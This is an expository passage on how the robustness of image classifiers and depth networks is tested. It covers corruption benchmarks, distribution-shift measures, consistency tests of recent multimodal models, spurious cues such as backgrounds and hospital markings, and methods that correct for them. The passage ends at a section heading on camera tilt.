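Another approach is to keep the original images and degrade them by known amounts. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich did this to the ImageNet test images for *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The result, ImageNet-C, has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
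- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each type comes in five severities. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare a model's errors with those of AlexNet. For each type,

corruption error = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

where E is the model's error rate at each severity and A is AlexNet's. The average over the 15 types is the mean corruption error. Suppose a model misclassifies 35, 45, 55, 65 and 75 percent of images as fog thickens, while AlexNet misclassifies 54, 65, 74, 81 and 86 percent. The sums are 275 and 360, so the model's corruption error for fog is 76 percent.

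This apparent improvement in robustness may only reflect the model's lower error on clear images. If that error is 24 percent and AlexNet's is 44, fog added a total of 155 points to the model's five error rates and 140 to AlexNet's. By this relative measure the model scores 111 percent, which is worse than AlexNet. ResNet-50, a widely used network, had a mean corruption error of 76.7 percent but a relative score of 105 percent. Some larger networks did better than AlexNet on both measures. The biggest ResNeXt, a later relative of ResNet, had a mean corruption error of 62.2 percent and a relative score of 80.1.

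Even mild changes to an image can alter a model's answer. Hendrycks and Dietterich also made short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. When only the image's scale changed, a ResNet-18 gave different answers for neighbouring frames 15.6 percent of the time.

"Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations" asks researchers not to train models on its 15 test corruptions, because this would make the models look more robust than they are. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one kind of blur did not learn to handle other kinds.

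### Accuracy beyond what the original test predicts

Other test sets use unedited photographs from new settings. ObjectNet shows objects in a variety of scenes, and 113 of its classes also appear in ImageNet. WILDS is a collection of tasks in which the source of the images changes, for example to new camera sites for wildlife photographs or another hospital for tissue slides.

When a new training method raises accuracy on such a test, the model may have become more robust, or it may just have become a better classifier in general. Taori and colleagues separate the two with a measure they call effective robustness:

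effective robustness = accuracy on the shifted test − accuracy predicted from the original test

The prediction comes from a curve fitted to ordinary models. The straight line that Recht and colleagues found for ImageNet gives a rough example. An ordinary classifier with 80 percent accuracy on the original images should score 1.11 × 80 − 20.2, or 68.6 percent, on the new ones. A classifier with the same original accuracy that scores 71 percent on the new images has an effective robustness of 2.4 points.

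High effective robustness alone does not make a method worthwhile, because accuracy can still fall on both the original and the new images. Suppose special training takes the ordinary classifier from 80 to 75 percent on the original images and from 68.6 to 66 percent on the new ones. The line predicts 63 percent on the new images for a classifier that scores 75 percent on the originals, so effective robustness is now 3 points. Taori and colleagues therefore also report the change in accuracy on the shifted images, here −2.6 points. Adversarially trained networks showed this pattern on a test that scores them on the worst of several similar video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points, yet the ResNet-50 versions scored 8.5 points lower on average than the same network with ordinary training.

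Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Accuracy on the original images predicted accuracy on the shifted ones very closely. Among ordinary models, the fit accounted for almost all the variation on the new ImageNet images and 95 percent of it on ObjectNet. Most methods meant to make models robust left accuracy close to what the fit predicted. Effective robustness, meaning accuracy beyond that prediction, was also specific to the type of test. Effective robustness on the new ImageNet images had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness to corruptions and −0.05 with effective robustness to adversarial attacks. Training on far more varied data was the main exception, but its benefit was small and unreliable. At best, it reduced the drop on the new ImageNet images from 8.6 to 7.5 points, and one network trained on 300 million images gained nothing.

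The relation also holds outside ImageNet. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found strong correlations for satellite images, wildlife photographs and object pose estimation, across different network designs, amounts of data and training lengths. The correlation was weaker for some corruptions of CIFAR-10 and for the tissue slides in WILDS. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that it can even turn negative (see the next section).

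Recht and colleagues offer a simple model of why accuracies might line up. Each image has a difficulty t, and the difficulties in a test set follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². A classifier with skill s gets an image right with probability Φ(s − t), where Φ converts a number of standard deviations into a probability. Averaged over the test set,

accuracy = Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

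If the new images are harder on average but equally varied, μ rises and σ stays the same. Every classifier then drops by the same number of standard deviations.

The CIFAR-10 results fit this theoretical model closely. The weakest vision model in the table fell from 85.6 to 73.1 percent, or from 1.06 to 0.62 standard deviations. The strongest fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent, or from 2.14 to 1.70. Both fell by about 0.45 standard deviations, so on this scale the better model was no more resistant to the change. It lost fewer percentage points because the same shift lowers accuracy less near 100 percent. The slope of 1.69 is therefore weak evidence that robustness improves with accuracy. Recht and colleagues present the theoretical model as an illustration and do not claim that it is the true explanation.

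Because of the near-linear relation, someone choosing between two classifiers can usually expect the one with the higher score on a standard test to do better elsewhere too. But the size of the drop differs from one shift to another, so a hospital that wants to know a classifier's accuracy on its own slides still has to label some of them.

### Real robustness or familiar conditions

In 2021, OpenAI released CLIP, a model that learned to match 400 million images with their captions. It can classify a picture without further training by choosing the label that best fits the image. CLIP did much better than ImageNet-trained models on the older tests of distribution shift, which seemed to confirm the hope that varied training data would make models robust.

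Blurred, noisy, foggy and heavily compressed pictures are common on the web. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION-400M, a public collection of captioned web images, and easily found pictures resembling the corruptions in ImageNet-C. These corruptions are not new to a model trained on such a collection, which is a reason to doubt that ImageNet-C tests how the model handles unfamiliar images.

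Nobody can list every condition a classifier will meet, so testers use a few unfamiliar conditions to stand in for the rest. If a network recognises vans in fog without having been trained on foggy images, there is some reason to expect that it will also recognise them in smoke or dust. If its training data included thousands of vans in fog, the same result shows only that it can handle fog. The test is then equivalent to an ordinary held-out accuracy test. It is still useful to someone who cares about fog, but it no longer provides evidence about conditions that nobody anticipated.

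Mayilvahanan and colleagues removed images from CLIP's training data to test how much of its success on shifted versions of ImageNet comes from training on similar images. In 2023, they retrained CLIP without the images most similar to those in the tests. Accuracy fell on some tests but remained high overall, so near copies of the test images cannot explain most of CLIP's gains. In 2024, they removed whole styles, so that a model trained on photographs had no drawings or paintings in its training data. They found that a significant part of performance depended on having the tested style in the training data. CLIP had evidently learned something general from its data, but less than one would infer from its scores on sketches and paintings.

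### Distortions that the web does not contain

Li and colleagues tried to restore the original purpose of ImageNet-C by inventing six distortions that are rare even on the web. They applied each at five strengths to ImageNet pictures, which they sorted into 16 broad classes such as dog, boat and chair. They tested 58 vision models and 19 people. The people saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and then had two seconds to choose one of 16 icons. The table gives the best result among the models for which they list scores by distortion.

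| Distortion | Effect on the picture | Best model | Best person | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 53.6% | 58.0% | 50.8% |
| Glitched | Shifts regions sideways and separates the colours | 78.2% | 78.7% | 71.0% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture in short, bent strokes | 58.2% | 55.3% | 43.6% |
| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 98.6% | 63.4% | 53.1% |
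| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping shapes | 81.0% | 40.4% | 34.3% |
| Stickers | Covers the picture with patches of other pictures | 53.4% | 35.7% | 29.1% |

The best models roughly matched the best people on the first three distortions and easily beat them on the others. The best single model averaged 67.5 percent over all six, compared with 55.2 percent when taking the best person for each distortion. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models that are now far out of date, averaged 54.1 and 50.2 percent. A few years earlier, people had been far better than any model at recognising distorted pictures.

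These results are good evidence that the success of models trained on web-scale data is not due only to familiarity with the old tests. The listed ones scored between 36 and 68 percent, while older convolutional networks such as ResNet-50 scored between 19 and 33 percent, and guessing would score about 6 percent. The newer models are also larger and differ in design, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

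The human comparison also needs some care because each participant saw only two of the six distortions, in five blocks of pictures each. The "best person" for any distortion was therefore the best of about six students. The models also seem to have won partly by means other than recognising the object. At full strength the stickers hide about 92 percent of the object, and Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the remaining background as a shortcut. Models and people also often made mistakes on different pictures.

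LAION-C, like ImageNet-C, can lose its value once developers train models on its distortions. To show that the distorted pictures still held enough information to classify, Li and colleagues trained a network on 336,000 other pictures with the same six distortions. Its accuracy rose from 51.2 to 93.6 percent on vertical lines and from 45.2 to 80.6 percent on mosaics. A developer who did this would get a high score, but it would be no new evidence of how the model handles other distortions. Li and colleagues ask others not to train on LAION-C except for analysis.

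Familiar corruptions still cause errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested six models from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. These are general-purpose networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for other software to use. DINOv2, from Meta, learned from 142 million images without captions. The table shows how many points of accuracy one model from each family lost on ImageNet and Food101, averaged over several corruption strengths. Food101 contains images of 101 kinds of dish.

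| Change to the image | CLIP, ImageNet | DINOv2, ImageNet | CLIP, Food101 | DINOv2, Food101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 68.4% | 86.6% | 92.0% | 94.1% |
| Contrast | −1.1 | −0.2 | −1.1 | −2.3 |
| JPEG compression | −3.3 | −2.0 | −4.6 | −2.9 |
| Fog | −2.4 | −0.5 | −3.7 | −3.2 |
| Defocus blur | −8.3 | −4.4 | −10.3 | −7.1 |
| Frosted-glass blur | −9.4 | −3.7 | −9.1 | −6.8 |
| Frost | −7.0 | −3.0 | −12.7 | −9.1 |

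DINOv2 handled the changes better in most cases, but the comparison is uneven because its classifier was trained on labelled examples of the classes, while CLIP was given only their names. Size had no consistent effect, as larger CLIP models generally produced less stable embeddings than smaller ones, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. These models date from 2021 and 2023, so the losses may be smaller in current systems, but many products still use models of this kind as components. Liu and colleagues found that the same changes also degraded depth estimates, and a later section covers such tests.

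### Right once and right every time

The newest general-purpose models answer most simple questions about pictures correctly, so a single score no longer distinguishes them well. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests how consistently they do so, using 136 families of four closely related questions, 544 in all. The questions are meant to be easy for people, and 58 percent of them come with an image. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them.

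Each of 18 models answered every question six times. From these answers, Kelly and colleagues calculated the share that were right and the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers out of 16.

| Model | Single answer | All 16 answers | All 16, vision questions | All 16, mathematical and symbolic questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
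| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% | 98.3% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 81.7% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 77.3% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% | 83.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 51.5% | 75.2% |

Some decline is unavoidable when one mistake in 16 counts as failure. If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread at random, it would have passed only about 70 percent of families. It passed 92.4 percent because its mistakes were concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always got wrong. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model never answered correctly and half from answers that varied between tries. Asking several times and taking the most common answer would fix many of the errors that varied, but none on the questions a model never answered correctly.

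Errors in visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers. The most common were misjudging a position, direction or path, and miscounting objects. A language model assigned these causes, and a second one from another company attributed almost the same share, 72 percent, to perception. The share is high partly because more than half the questions involve an image. Giving models more time to reason provides stronger evidence that vision is the weak point. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its consistent score rose from 55.1 to 97.5 percent on mathematical and symbolic questions, but only from 66.8 to 69.9 percent on vision questions. Longer reasoning helps little if the model has misread the image. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a set of 2,876 visual questions that people find easy, also found consistent weaknesses in current models.

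These results do not show that the models are less reliable than people. People working alone were right 90.8 percent of the time on one question from each family, but nobody measured how consistent they would be over 16 answers. The questions are also far from a fair sample of everyday use, because Kelly and colleagues kept only those that at least one of a handful of models had got wrong.

ImageNet-A, an earlier test built with such a filter, contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified. Taori and colleagues found that models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance on it, while for stronger models each extra point on ImageNet came with at least eight on ImageNet-A. The photographs had been hard mainly for models like the ResNet-50 used to select them. Sixteen of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam* were released after Kelly and colleagues had finished collecting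 questions, so the filter did not target them directly. Later models may still improve faster on this test than they do in general.

Models may also improve because the questions end up in their training data. Kelly and colleagues have published 112 of the questions and keep the other 432 private. This protects the exact wording and pictures of the private questions, but developers can still study the public ones and train their models on many similar questions, such as ones about steaming mugs.

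## Experiments and studies on misleading cues

To find which feature a classifier depends on, researchers separate a cue from the object it usually accompanies and check which of the two determines the classifier's prediction. They need this test because a drop in accuracy on new pictures does not identify the feature.

### Birds on the wrong background

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset called Waterbirds to study misleading cues. They cut birds out of photographs and pasted them onto new scenes. In the training set, 95 percent of the waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, have a lake or ocean behind them, and 95 percent of the landbirds have a forest. Of the 4,795 training pictures, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

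A classifier that uses only the background, like the one that used only the white line beneath a stop sign, would have an average accuracy of 95 percent but score 0 percent on both minority groups. A second classifier that recognises birds but misclassifies 5 percent of every group would also average 95 percent, but its worst-group accuracy would be 95 percent.

Real networks fall between relying only on the background and ignoring it. Sagawa and colleagues trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 until it classified every Waterbirds training picture correctly. On test pictures, its average accuracy was 97.3 percent, with each group weighted by its share of the training set, and its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 percent. A rule based only on the background would have scored zero on that group, so the network had learned something about birds. Its perfect score on the rare training pictures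 came largely from memorising them, since it did much worse on new ones of the same kind.

### Texture against shape

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 1,280 generated pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People saw each picture for 0.3 seconds and chose one of 16 classes. Among the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9 percent of the time. For four convolutional neural networks (CNNs) trained on ImageNet, the figure was 42.9 percent for AlexNet, 31.2 for GoogLeNet, 22.1 for ResNet-50 and 17.2 for VGG-16.

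Networks seem to rely on texture mainly because of the pictures they are trained on. A network restricted to patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show an object's outline, still had the right class among its top five answers for 70.0 percent of ImageNet pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet picture in the style of a randomly chosen painting, which made texture useless as a cue. The restricted network's top-five accuracy on these pictures was only 10.0 percent. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on them classified by shape rather than texture 81 percent of the time, so the design does not force a network to rely on texture. It was also more accurate than a ResNet-50 trained on normal pictures under almost every distortion they tried, except blur. Its accuracy on normal ImageNet pictures fell from 76.1 to 60.2 percent, but a network that was trained on both sets and then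 fine-tuned on the normal one reached 76.7 percent.

*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) criticises the cue-conflict test for giving the same score to a network that recognises 8 percent of shapes and 2 percent of textures as to one that recognises 80 and 20 percent. Many of the test's mixed pictures are also hard to recognise. When ImageNet-trained convolutional networks could choose from all their classes, they named the shape in 4 percent of the pictures on average and the texture in 21 percent, which implies a shape preference of 16 percent. When the same networks could choose only from the classes in the test, the figures for the same pictures were 20 and 30 percent, which implies a shape preference of 40 percent. People agreed with one another much less about the textures than about the shapes, which suggests that the textures were poor examples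 of their classes.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) instead removed one cue at a time. They smoothed away texture, or cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces to destroy shape. The table shows what share of its original accuracy each network kept, and the same for a group of 20 people. For the newer networks, it lists only the result on small pieces.

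| | Texture smoothed | Shuffled in a 3 by 3 grid | Shuffled in a 6 by 6 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | | | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network | | | 65% |
| People | | | 76% |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that these networks depend mainly on local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. But the comparison is uneven, because by their own measurements a smoothing filter of nearly the same strength left about half of the texture, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. So the 80 percent figure shows that the network can do without fine texture, but not that it makes little use of texture. The large gain from modern training is firmer evidence, because both versions of ResNet-50 were tested on the same shuffled pictures.

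The two kinds of experiment also measure different things. *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026) explains that a conflict test shows which cue a network follows when two disagree, and that a network can prefer texture there while still depending on shape in normal pictures. The original result still holds for the networks of its time, but training data and augmentation (altering training pictures by blurring or recolouring them) can change the preference a great deal. In the tests by Burgert and colleagues, models trained on pictures with captions came closest to people. They also cite work by Muttenthaler and colleagues in which similarity to human judgement depended more on what a model learned from than on its size.

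### Objects on borrowed backgrounds

For *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, and pasted the objects onto other backgrounds. Pasting leaves rough edges and itself lowers accuracy. A ResNet-50 scored 96.2 percent on the original pictures, 82.3 percent when the new background came from another picture of the same class, and 76.3 percent when it came from a randomly chosen class. The 6-point difference between the last two scores measures the effect of a misleading background, while the 20-point drop from the originals also includes the damage from pasting. Across five ImageNet-trained networks, the background effect ranged from 6 to 14 points.

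Networks trained on images with the object removed classified 40 to 50 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most damaging background for each object. For 87.5 percent of objects, at least one background made the network predict the background's class. Like the success rate of an adversarial attack, this figure describes a worst case found by search, so it gives little indication of how often a randomly chosen background would mislead the network.

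More accurate ImageNet networks extracted more information from backgrounds, yet misleading backgrounds affected them less. Training on images with randomly mixed backgrounds nearly removed the networks' dependence on backgrounds but somewhat reduced their accuracy on the original images. Some of that loss is probably unavoidable because the background may be the best evidence available when an object is small or blurred, and people use it too.

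### Hospitals and cameras

A misleading cue can also come from the equipment that took the picture. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues studied networks that detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, recount that such a network relied on marks specific to each hospital. Pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, so a mark that identified the hospital helped predict the diagnosis without revealing anything about the lungs. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (Yang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives metal tokens in the X-ray as an example. DeGrave and colleagues reported a similar problem in 2021 with networks meant to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays.

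Delzer and Bender measured how much a hospital cue can reduce a classifier's accuracy. They used microscope pictures of breast cancer tissue from two hospitals, one with pinker pictures and the other with more purple ones. They chose 1,000 pictures so that 98 percent of the healthy tissue came from one hospital and 98 percent of the cancerous tissue from the other. A ResNet-18 trained on 800 of them classified 99 percent of the remaining 200 correctly, so a developer with only these 1,000 pictures would have seen 99 percent accuracy. On a test set in which every combination of hospital and diagnosis was equally common, the model scored 55.3 percent, barely better than chance, and 9.2 percent on the worst combination.

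The researchers made that correlation extreme on purpose, but another of their datasets contains a natural one. In its 1,507 microscope pictures of ovarian follicles, a network must label each follicle as resting or growing. The correct cue is the number of cell layers, but growing follicles are usually also larger. The network classified 84.5 percent of test pictures correctly, but only 48.1 percent in the group on which it did worst. The second figure is rough because the test set had only about 150 pictures.

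Some of the traces that equipment leaves in a picture are invisible to people. *Invisible Shortcuts* (Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues, August 2026) examines why vision encoders such as CLIP register which camera took a picture and how software processed it. The paper attributes this to a correlation between such details and the subject of the picture. In a web collection of captioned pictures, for example, football photographs tend to have longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land.

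Stojnić and colleagues defined 22 JPEG compression settings and assigned one to each ImageNet class. They compressed each training picture with its class's setting with probability p, and otherwise with a setting chosen at random. As p rose, the trained network became less accurate on normal test pictures but more accurate on test pictures compressed by the same rule, because it had learned to use compression as a clue to the class. Its embeddings also contained more information about the camera's make and aperture, although the experiment had not linked these to the classes.

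Camera details had a similar effect. Stojnić and colleagues trained networks on three sets of 6.4 million captioned pictures, in which the links between camera settings and subject were natural, weaker or stronger. When the networks matched pictures by subject, the type of camera interfered most with the one trained on stronger links. Combining blurring, recolouring and colour removal during training greatly reduced this sensitivity. The natural links in ImageNet are much weaker than most of those created in the experiment, so the harm in ordinary use is probably smaller. Sensitivity to such traces also partly explains why some encoders are good at detecting AI-generated pictures.

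### Equal scores from different rules

If every waterbird in a dataset had water behind it and every landbird had forest, a rule based on birds and a rule based on backgrounds would agree on every picture, so neither training nor a test on similar pictures could favour one over the other. In 2020, Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification, meaning that a training procedure can produce many models that do equally well on the standard test but differ on stress tests. A stress test changes a condition that the standard test keeps fixed.

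ResNet-50 and EfficientNet-B0, a smaller network, have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 77.6 and 77.2 percent. In the background experiments, for example, ResNet-50 lost 6.0 points when backgrounds came from random classes instead of the correct one, while EfficientNet-B0 lost 11.9. Their different behaviour is less surprising because their designs differ. Underspecification is harder to guard against when two copies of one network differ only in the random numbers used in training, because a developer has no obvious reason to expect them to behave differently.

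A stress test can reveal that a network relies on a misleading cue only if the test changes that cue. Swapping backgrounds would not reveal reliance on traces of image compression, and testing at one new hospital could miss a cue that also appears in images from the training hospital.

### When better test scores predict worse results

Models with higher accuracy on data like their training data also do better on most tests where the data has shifted, but Sanyal and colleagues found conditions that reverse this relation. In one experiment, they labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, made some labels wrong, and coloured the digits so that colour partly predicted the label. They trained networks to fit every label, including the wrong ones, then tested them on correctly labelled digits whose colour was less closely linked to the label. Networks that did better on the original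 distribution also did better on this new test when few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it when many were.

They repeated the experiment with more than 400 networks on satellite pictures, using data in which the type of site correlated with its region. Half-random labels reversed the relation only among networks that had fitted every training label. Among networks that had not, the relation was weaker but still positive. It was clearly positive when the labels were correct, so misleading cues alone were not enough to reverse it.

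Memorising a wrong label requires some feature that distinguishes that picture from others like it, and such features have nothing to do with the task. A linear classifier that has memorised many wrong labels gives small weights to many irrelevant features. On familiar pictures their contributions do little harm, but a shift can push many of them in the same direction. Sanyal and colleagues prove that, for a picture classified as positive, the probability of an error after the shift is at least

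1 − exp( −k(τγ − C/k)² / (2σ²M²) )

where k is the number of irrelevant features in use, τ and M are the smallest and largest sizes of their weights, γ is how far the shift moves the features against those weights on average, σ is the spread of the shift, and C is the highest score of any picture. The result requires kτγ to be at least C, so that the average shift is large enough to cancel the score.

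For example, let every irrelevant weight be 0.01, with γ = 0.5, σ = 1 and C = 2. With 400 irrelevant features, the average shift just cancels a score of 2, and the lower bound on the probability of an error is zero. With 500, the probability is at least 92 percent, and with 1,000 an error is practically certain. The small contributions add up as in the linear account of adversarial examples, except that the change in conditions determines the direction of the shift.

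More training data does not always help. In a simulation with wrong labels, enlarging the training set raised accuracy on the original distribution but lowered it after the shift, because the network had more wrong labels to memorise. Few datasets have as many wrong labels as the one in the satellite experiment, so the reversal is probably uncommon. Still, when the data may contain a strong misleading cue, it makes sense to check the labels and to stop training before the network fits all of them.

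### Correcting for a known cue

Ordinary training minimises the average loss, so 56 waterbirds on land count for very little. Group-robust training, also called group DRO, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

min over θ of max over g of E[ L(θ, x, y) | group g ]

Each group g is a combination of a label and a cue, such as waterbirds on land. The algorithm keeps a weight for each group and raises it when that group's loss is high.

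Sagawa and colleagues found that prioritising the group with the highest loss is not enough for a large network. Once the network has memorised every training picture, the loss is close to zero in all groups, so there is no group left to prioritise. They therefore added a strong penalty on large parameters, which prevents perfect memorisation.

| Training on Waterbirds | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
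|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.3% | 60.0% |
| Ordinary, strong penalty | 95.7% | 21.3% |
| Group-robust | 97.4% | 76.9% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty | 96.6% | 84.6% |
| Group-robust, strong penalty, adjusted for group size | 93.7% | 90.5% |

The penalty alone lowered accuracy on the rare pictures, because a network that can't fit every picture gets the rare ones wrong. The adjustment in the last row adds C/√n to the loss of a group with n pictures, because small groups lose more accuracy between training and test. With C = 2, the best value found, this adds 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and about 0.03 for the largest group. Showing the network each group equally often also worked well. In a separate comparison with more tuning, it reached 88.0 percent on the worst group, against 91.4 for group-robust training and 63.7 for ordinary training. Most of the gain over ordinary training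 therefore came from knowing which group each picture belonged to.

Last-layer retraining takes less computation. Its premise is that a network trained on biased data has already learned to recognise birds, but its last layer gives too much weight to the background. A developer keeps the earlier layers fixed and retrains the last one on a small set with equal numbers of images from every group. Delzer and Bender report that its inventors, Kirichenko and colleagues, matched methods such as group-robust training with a retraining set a quarter the size of the original training data.

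Those results came from datasets with plenty of rare cases for tuning. Delzer and Bender tested five methods under harder conditions, with eight training pictures and two validation pictures in each rare group, except in the follicle data. Two of the methods, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, estimate which direction in the network's internal numbers corresponds to the cue, then remove it or train the network not to respond to it. CFKD uses an image generator to alter pictures until the network changes its answer. A teacher then labels the altered pictures, and those in which only the cue changed are added to the training set. The table shows the results on the two medical datasets.

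| Method | Cancer tissue, mean of groups | Cancer tissue, worst group | Follicles, mean of groups | Follicles, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 9.2% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 63.2% | 23.0% | 82.7% | 70.8% |
| Group-robust training | 72.6% | 53.9% | 79.2% | 66.7% |
| P-ClArC | 72.1% | 62.6% | 76.6% | 66.7% |
| RR-ClArC | 81.3% | 68.7% | 79.8% | 66.7% |
| CFKD | 78.7% | 45.9% | 83.9% | 66.7% |

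CFKD had the highest mean accuracy in six of nine tests, which also covered artificial squares and photographs of faces. But a network trained on a balanced version of the data served as its teacher, in place of a human expert, and no other method had such help. Bender is also one of CFKD's inventors. Last-layer retraining was at a disadvantage because it had to reuse training pictures, and in most tests the network already classified all 32 of them correctly, which left almost nothing to learn from. With only two validation pictures per rare group, choosing the best version of any method was partly luck.

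### Cues that nobody has listed

All of these methods except CFKD require knowing which pictures contain the cue, though approximate knowledge can be enough. Sagawa and colleagues tested this on photographs of celebrities in which hair colour correlated with gender. They replaced the gender label with one for wearing lipstick and added four irrelevant labels. Worst-group accuracy was 78.9 percent, compared with 86.7 percent with the gender label and 37.8 percent with ordinary training. Someone still had to suspect that gender or something close to it mattered.

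Delzer and Bender tried to find the groups automatically with SpRAy, which maps the pixels that influenced each answer and clusters similar maps. It worked well on pictures of plain squares. On the cancer tissue it picked out a black bar that crossed a few pictures, and on the faces it grouped people by background colour instead of gender. Both may have been real cues, but they were not the ones under study. In four of the nine tests SpRAy gave no usable labels.

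Even a correct list of groups may be too coarse. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the mix of species within the rare group of Waterbirds without changing the backgrounds. Worst-group accuracy dropped notably for most existing correction methods, and by about 35 percent for one of the methods that had done best on the original data.

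The problem is larger for vision-language models, whose training data is too vast for anyone to label its cues. Yang and colleagues therefore started with 11,225 questions about pictures that GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and human reviewers picked out those where a misleading cue seemed responsible. An open umbrella, for instance, might lead a model to answer that it is raining on a sunny day. The researchers then generated pictures with and without each cue and kept the cues that lowered the accuracy of at least one of three models by 30 points or more. The resulting benchmark, SpuriVerse, covers 124 cues.

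All 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested scored below the 40.7 percent expected from guessing on the original 124 pictures, and the best scored 37.9 percent. On ordinary questions from the same sources, the models scored between 64 and 85 percent. GPT-4o's 15.3 percent on the original pictures means little, because the researchers chose questions it got wrong. The other models' results are more informative, because a score below chance suggests that something drew them towards a particular wrong answer. On the generated pictures containing the cues, the best model scored 51.5 percent. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures do not describe the much stronger models of late 2026.

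Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model can learn to resist cues absent from its training. They trained two small models on generated pictures containing some of the cues and tested them on the others. Accuracy on the original pictures rose from 41.6 to 80.0 percent for Llama 3.2 and from 35.2 to 78.4 percent for Qwen 2.5, but accuracy on ordinary questions fell by 17 points for Llama and 14 for Qwen. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models had needed shortcuts to do well on ordinary questions. But the most obvious cue in the training pictures pointed to a wrong answer, so the models may instead have learned to avoid the most obvious answer, which is usually right for ordinary pictures. Adding ordinary questions to the training reduced Llama's drop to 9 points, but its accuracy on unfamiliar cues was then 71.2 percent.

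## Laboratory tests of depth estimation

A classifier can sometimes avoid a misleading cue by learning a better one. A depth network has fewer alternatives, because a photograph does not record distance. Each pixel records light that arrived along one line, and the surface that sent it could be anywhere on that line. With two cameras a known distance apart, a computer can find the same point in both pictures and calculate where the two lines cross. With a single picture, the network has to infer distance from cues that correlated with it in the training data. If a cue no longer corresponds to the same distance, the estimate will be wrong, however sharp the picture is.

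### Position against apparent size

People use many visual cues to judge depth. Distant objects look smaller, appear closer to the horizon and can be hidden behind nearer ones. Their texture looks finer, and parallel lines seem to converge with distance. In *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, van Dijk and de Croon (2019) expected only an object's position and apparent size to matter much in KITTI's driving scenes. They tested which of the two determined the output of MonoDepth, a 2017 network.

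Either cue gives the distance Z by simple geometry:

from size: Z = f · H / h

from position: Z = f · Y / y

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, H is the object's true height, and h is its height in the picture. Y is the camera's height above the road, and y is the distance in the picture from the horizon down to the point where the object meets the road. The size formula works only if the network recognises a car and has learned how big cars are. The position formula works for any object standing on a flat road if the camera's height and tilt are known.

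Van Dijk and de Croon cut objects, mostly cars, out of KITTI pictures and pasted them into free spaces in other KITTI pictures, at one to three times their original distance. In one set of pictures, the object's position and size both changed with distance, as they would on a real road, and in the other sets only one of them did. When both changed, MonoDepth's estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When only position changed, it slightly overestimated the distance and its estimates varied more. When only size changed, its estimate stayed the same, even when the car had shrunk to a third of its size. MonoDepth therefore relied mainly on position, though size made its estimates a little more consistent.

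### What one degree of tilt does

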